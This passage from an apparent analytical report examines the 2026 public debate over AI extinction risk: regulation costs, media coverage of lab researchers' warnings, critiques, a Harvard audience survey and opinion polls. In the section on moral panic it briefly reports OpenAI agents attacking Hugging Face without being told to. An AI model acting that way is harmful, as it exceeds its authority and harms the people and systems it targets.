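Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience would be enough. Some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may always be easier to carry out than to defend against. Even where defenders could eventually win, attackers might get powerful AI before anyone had fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. These are good reasons not to rely on resilience alone, but they don't make it less useful, and people in all three camps could support better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks.

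### What safety rules cost

Opponents of regulation often argue that it would make the United States lose an AI race with China. Wilson replied in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (2024) that safety testing is cheap compared with training. Alexander later quantified this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025).

He estimated the annual budgets of the testing groups METR and Apollo Research at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. Training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would probably cost at least $25 billion, so the testing would add about 0.1 percent to the cost. People at AI companies told him the figure was closer to 1 percent, including delay, staff and added complexity. He allowed another 1 percent for future rules, such as requirements for outside audits and devices that report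 where chips are.

Alexander estimated that American companies had about ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones. A cost of 2 percent would reduce that lead to about 9.8 times. He thought selling advanced chips to China could do far more damage, shrinking America's advantage in new computing power from roughly thirtyfold to less than twofold.

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on the blog Strange Loop Canon, accepts most of Scott's premises but not his conclusion. It argues that the direct cost of rules is a poor guide to their effect, because rules slow down everyone who has to work around them. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but it affects how quickly the others can work. Rules also tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 11 attacks.

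Alexander's 1 percent already included delay and complexity, so the reply partly answers a claim he didn't make. But that figure came from informal conversations, and delay is hard to express as a share of training costs. He thought America's tenfold advantage amounted to a lead of one to two years. If safety rules delayed a release by a month, they would use up 4 to 8 percent of that lead, even if the tests themselves cost almost nothing. A company could avoid much of this delay by running the tests while it prepared the model for release.

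Alexander thinks SB 53 is less of a burden than laws like Colorado's, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. Such a law affects thousands of small organisations with no legal department, whereas SB 53 affects a handful of very rich companies. The blogger also wants to judge each rule separately, and concedes that most current proposals don't yet seem to do serious harm.

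The blogger fears that modest requirements will grow into a large bureaucracy, but Alexander thinks they could prevent one, because governments overreact after disasters and even a small AI attack could lead to much harsher laws. If safety rules halved the chance of such an attack and added 1 percent to the cost of training, he thinks they would probably be worth it.

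## How the warnings are described and heard

Most voters hear about AI catastrophe from headlines and short clips, and few will ever read a draft treaty or a company's risk report. In September 2026, two posts on X reached tens of millions of people within days but lost much of their intended meaning as people repeated them.

### The posts of September 2026

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. That summer's hacking incidents had also alarmed many researchers. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards AI that builds its own successors was risky, and that he favoured binding rules to slow every company down.

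Two days later Jacob Coxon, who was 27, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years training models, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff had but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

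Coxon's argument was narrower than many summaries of it. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he didn't call the safety work fake.

That night Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and wrote, "[W]e really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as writing that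 "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", the British radio station Gaydio reports. He was worried about superintelligence, which he thought might arise when AI built a smarter version of itself. He said this was happening faster than people at the company had expected. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how such a system would wipe people out.

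Politicians responded within days. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers", according to Axios. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). In Britain, the politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty. Paul Christiano's warning the same week about losing control of superintelligence added to the alarm.

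### What the headlines left out

Most headline writers got Hubinger's number right. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* both kept "more than". The more serious problem was that the headlines left out which AI he meant.

| What Hubinger said | How it appeared | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
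|---|---|---|
| The risk from present models is low | Usually missing from the headline | The chatbot on my phone might kill me |
| He fears superintelligence that comes from AI improving itself | "AI" | All AI is equally dangerous |
| More than 10 percent | "10%" in one headline | He thinks the risk is no higher than that |
| Within the next decade | "This decade" in one report | He means by 2030, not 2036 |

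The "10%" figure comes from Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. Hubinger gave a lower limit but no upper one, so 15 or 40 percent would fit his words better than 10. "This decade" comes from Axios, which was summarising three people. It fits Coxon, who wrote of the end of the decade, but Hubinger's deadline was several years later.

Maxwell's summary, just below the headline, restored the point that current risks are low. But it also said the 10 percent applied "without proper safeguards", a condition that wasn't in Hubinger's original post. That condition would make the figure a claim about what happens by default, but Hubinger appears to have been giving his overall forecast.

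Even the accurate headlines were worded oddly, giving a 10 percent chance that AI "could" kill everyone. Literally, that is the chance that AI will become able to do it, which is less alarming than the chance that it will. Hubinger had put the "could" and the number in separate sentences. Few readers probably took the headlines literally, though, and his own wording was loose.

The title of computer scientist Cal Newport's article, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presents a warning as a threat, but the article itself is more careful. Newport argues that the danger lies in a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools, few safety checks and permission to run for days without supervision. He contrasts them with ordinary coding agents, and mentions that OpenAI had scanned tens of millions of records of the ordinary agents at work and found no high-severity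 incidents. He wants companies to stop building the dangerous kind, and thinks they would lose almost nothing by doing so.

Newport's distinction is useful and resembles the rare-failure view. But he says Hubinger was "likely referring" to these agents, whereas Hubinger said he meant superintelligence. Newport doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own. If he's right, that is a reason to reject Hubinger's estimate, but the estimate was still about superintelligence.

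The researchers themselves caused some of the confusion. Hubinger put his most frightening sentence in a post that didn't mention present models, much as Christiano had put his probabilities in a footnote. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, Coxon said that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*. That comparison was likely to make television viewers picture killer robots.

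### Why 10 percent can sound small or enormous

Most people leave their umbrellas at home when the forecast gives a 10 percent chance of rain, but nobody would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing, because the loss would be so much greater. Hubinger's figure may reassure someone who hears it as a prediction of what will probably happen, since it seems to mean that we'll most likely be fine, but it will horrify someone who hears it as a safety rating.

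Axios explains that inside an AI company, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. This warning is about the next generation of aircraft, so it doesn't cover the passenger's own flight, just as Hubinger's warning didn't cover present models.

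People also compare a number with what they expected to hear. At the February summit of leading advocates, the median estimate of existential catastrophe from any cause was 25 percent, so a colleague who said "more than 10" might have sounded moderate or even hopeful. Many members of the public probably assumed that AI companies considered their products safe, so the news to them was that a person in charge of safety disagreed.

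The campaign group PauseAI also uses an aircraft comparison. In *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, it asks whether you would join a test flight if the engineers saw a 14 percent chance of a crash. The figure is based on AI researchers' average estimate of the chance of a very bad outcome, such as extinction, once someone builds superintelligence. The typical researcher's answer is lower, at 5 percent in Grace's 2023 survey, but most passengers would refuse to fly at that risk too.

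The comparison with flying makes the risk look better measured than it is, because airlines have records of millions of flights and there are no such records for superintelligence. It also implies that staying on the ground is safe, which Bostrom disputes in the case of AI. In another respect it understates the problem, because a nervous passenger can decline to board, but people who want no part in building superintelligence would still share the consequences.

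### Whether the alarm is advertising

Many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible blunder or calculated marketing. The suspicion was natural, since Anthropic was weeks from a planned stock market listing that could value it at around $2 trillion.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real but argues that a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement, "intentional or not". He reasons that investors who pay record prices want the most powerful technology in history, and few things sound more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. Such a machine would surely be able to handle office work too. He adds that prominent people called for a pause in March 2023, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed.

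Coxon had anticipated the charge and wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt". He later said he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", according to Axios' *Scoop*. This is a good but incomplete answer to anyone who thinks he was trying to raise the share price, since he still has equity in OpenAI. It doesn't cover Hubinger and Marks, who were still at Anthropic, or answer Serazio, who is writing about the effect of such warnings and not the motive.

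The posts would have been strange advertising, though, because Hubinger was telling potential investors that his company had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the warnings could be "PR and marketing", but she also said she would plead with investors not to put money into the company. If many investors agreed with her, the warnings could have hurt Anthropic. To show that alarm sells AI, Serazio would need evidence that it changes what investors or customers do. The boom after March 2023 isn't enough, because the products were also getting much better.

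In a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen borrowed an economists' story about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers got rich from the ban. He thinks sincere believers in AI risk similarly give cover to people who want regulation to protect them from competition. As an example of regulation helping big companies, he says America's largest banks grew even larger after a 2010 law meant to rein them in. He also counts many paid safety researchers as bootleggers, because their salaries depend on fear of AI.

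Companies do sometimes use regulation to keep rivals out, so the accusation is worth checking case by case. It doesn't fit the new state laws in California, New York and Illinois well, because most of their requirements don't apply to small competitors. Andreessen also has a financial stake, since his firm invests in AI companies that might prefer fewer rules. He acknowledges that questioning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments need an answer.

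In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says the industry has imposed the whole story on everyone else. He thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations the rest of us can't understand, and may now believe it themselves. He is dismayed that so few journalists asked what Coxon and Hubinger based their claims on. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter's only reply was "Wow. Oh my god."

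Ball's criticism of the coverage is fair. An interviewer could have asked Hinton which systems he meant, how he arrived at his figure, and what would change his mind. But the warnings didn't begin with today's AI companies. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and Soares and Yudkowsky, whom he also cites, want to stop the companies from building superintelligence at all. The industry's power better explains why the press listened in September than where the warnings came from.

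### Panic, expertise and numbers

Andreessen calls the fear of AI a moral panic, an irrational alarm that spreads from person to person. He says every important technology has caused one, from electric lighting to the internet. He concedes that a panic may start from a legitimate concern, but thinks it inflates that concern until people can no longer address it sensibly. He also compares the movement to apocalyptic cults, whose members expect a total transformation of the world that only the devoted can prevent or survive.

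A history of false alarms is a reason to be sceptical of the next one, but it can't show that the next one is false, and a movement that resembles a cult could still be right about AI. Andreessen also argues that the fear is a category error. He says AI is mathematics and code, so it doesn't want anything and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Soares and Yudkowsky would answer that AI doesn't need to be alive, since they use "wanting" only to describe behaviour. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't alive, and nobody had told them to attack it. That incident doesn't show that AI will try to kill people, but it counts against Andreessen's assurance that people control AI like any other machine.

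In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) accepts that AI poses serious risks and that people should warn about them, but he objects to putting a number on them. Gold argues that when Hubinger, the head of alignment science at a leading company, says "10 percent", most people assume it is an expert's estimate. Epidemiologists could study infected populations and earlier outbreaks during the COVID-19 pandemic, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold adds that Hubinger finished college in 2019 and that his expertise is in alignment, not in how governments, infrastructure or biology work.

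Gold is right that a percentage from someone with an impressive title can make a guess look like a measurement. Hinton has said much the same about estimates like his own. But without a number, one listener might take "a serious risk" to mean one chance in a thousand and another might take it to mean one in two. Hubinger's figure, though rough, lets people see that he disagrees both with researchers who would say 1 percent and with Yudkowsky. A speaker could meet most of Gold's objection by giving a range and saying plainly that it is a personal judgement. Hubinger did write "I personally think", but that was easy to miss beside the rest.

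### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

After Coxon told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the AI industry, responded in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He first defends Coxon against false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and against accusations, made without real evidence, that Coxon was a Democratic operative. Marcus considers Coxon's post valuable testimony about what people at the companies believe, but he doesn't think those people know enough about the world outside their field to judge whether the belief is correct.

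Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually. But he doubts that machines will try to take over any time soon, and says he has never seen a sophisticated account of how they would kill every last person. Much of what advocates say to the public lacks such an account, which weakens the case for extinction more than the case for takeover.

The full title of Marcus's article ends with "by 2030", which makes its claim weaker than it might seem. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent over ten years and the same every year, the chance by the end of 2030 is only about 4 percent. Marcus could easily be right about 2030 even if Hubinger were right about the decade.

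Gary Marcus's main complaint is that a decade of apocalyptic warnings has made things worse. AI already does harm, he argues, and every new warning of doom brings the companies more money and power. But in October he also predicted that AI would lead to loss of life and said that self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks weren't enough, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. He had also called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. Many advocates want similar laws, though they put the chance of extinction far higher than he does.

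The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people worry less about AI's present harms. In three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were more concerned about the present harms than about catastrophe.

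These results are good evidence against the idea that fearing extinction more makes people worry less about everything else. They are weaker evidence about institutions, which have limited time and money. A senator who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on biased hiring software, and an editor has only one front page. Reading a few headlines in an experiment is also very different from living through weeks of coverage like that of September 2026. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't test whether frightening warnings bring in investment, the part of Marcus's complaint that seems to anger him most.

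### What happened to an audience at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the opinions of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees, who answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

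Before and after a talk, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, choosing from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent, but 54 people didn't change their answer. Using the middle of each range, the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

| How much people already knew about the arguments | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
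|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their minds most, perhaps because they were hearing good arguments for the first time or because they didn't yet know the best replies. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Only two self-described experts lowered their estimates, too few to show that experts find the case unconvincing.

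The audience was very unusual, since these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book about human extinction and 57 percent of them already put the risk at 40 percent or higher. They were also told to assume that AI companies would go on largely unimpeded, so they were estimating what happens by default. Their 60–80 percent isn't comparable to the 5 percent median among AI researchers, because Grace and colleagues didn't ask the researchers to make that assumption.

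Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. No comparison group heard a critic instead, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper, so he has an obvious interest in the result, though he and Kestin discuss most of these weaknesses. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that one evening with a skilled advocate can raise some interested people's estimates. The event didn't bring the typical listener to the near-certainty that the book argues for.

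### What the public tells pollsters

After the September posts, some writers described the public as close to panic. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk". Common Dreams put 63 percent in its headline and used the word "fear". Landymore (2026) chose the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. All three appear to describe the same poll. But people can see a moderate risk, and take precautions against it, without being terrified.

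Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. These figures don't show how likely respondents thought that outcome was, since someone with a p(doom) of 1 percent could honestly answer "very concerned", and so could someone at 99 percent.

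Poll results can vary widely with the wording of the question. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a late-spring poll of 3,008 registered voters that asked about likelihood instead of concern. In that poll, 27 percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. A separate YouGov survey asked about technology in general and found that 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race.

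| Pollster | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | I am concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov | I am concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument, reported by Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The polls also differ in date and sample, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But "could potentially threaten" is much easier to agree with than "will end".

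Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing it on their own. Fifty-two percent chose human misuse and 33 percent chose AI agents. Most of the public's fear is therefore probably not of the disaster that Soares and Yudkowsky describe, and a politician who quotes the 73 percent as support for their theory is exaggerating that support.

The Quinnipiac poll can't show how much the September posts changed opinion. It found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. To measure the effect on fears about survival, Quinnipiac would have needed to ask the same question about survival shortly before Coxon resigned. Concern also varies by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats considered AI's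 risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

Most people seem to want caution without giving up AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. When asked what American AI companies should do, 47 percent of respondents wanted them to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about AI's scientific advances.

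People can support a safety rule in a poll without giving anything up, so these figures don't show how many would base their vote on the issue. In the poll that Jain reports, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and still left AI out of their top two. People can worry about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first, so Jain's headline goes too far in saying they "don't care". The pollsters finished their interviews three months before Coxon resigned, and AI may rank higher now.
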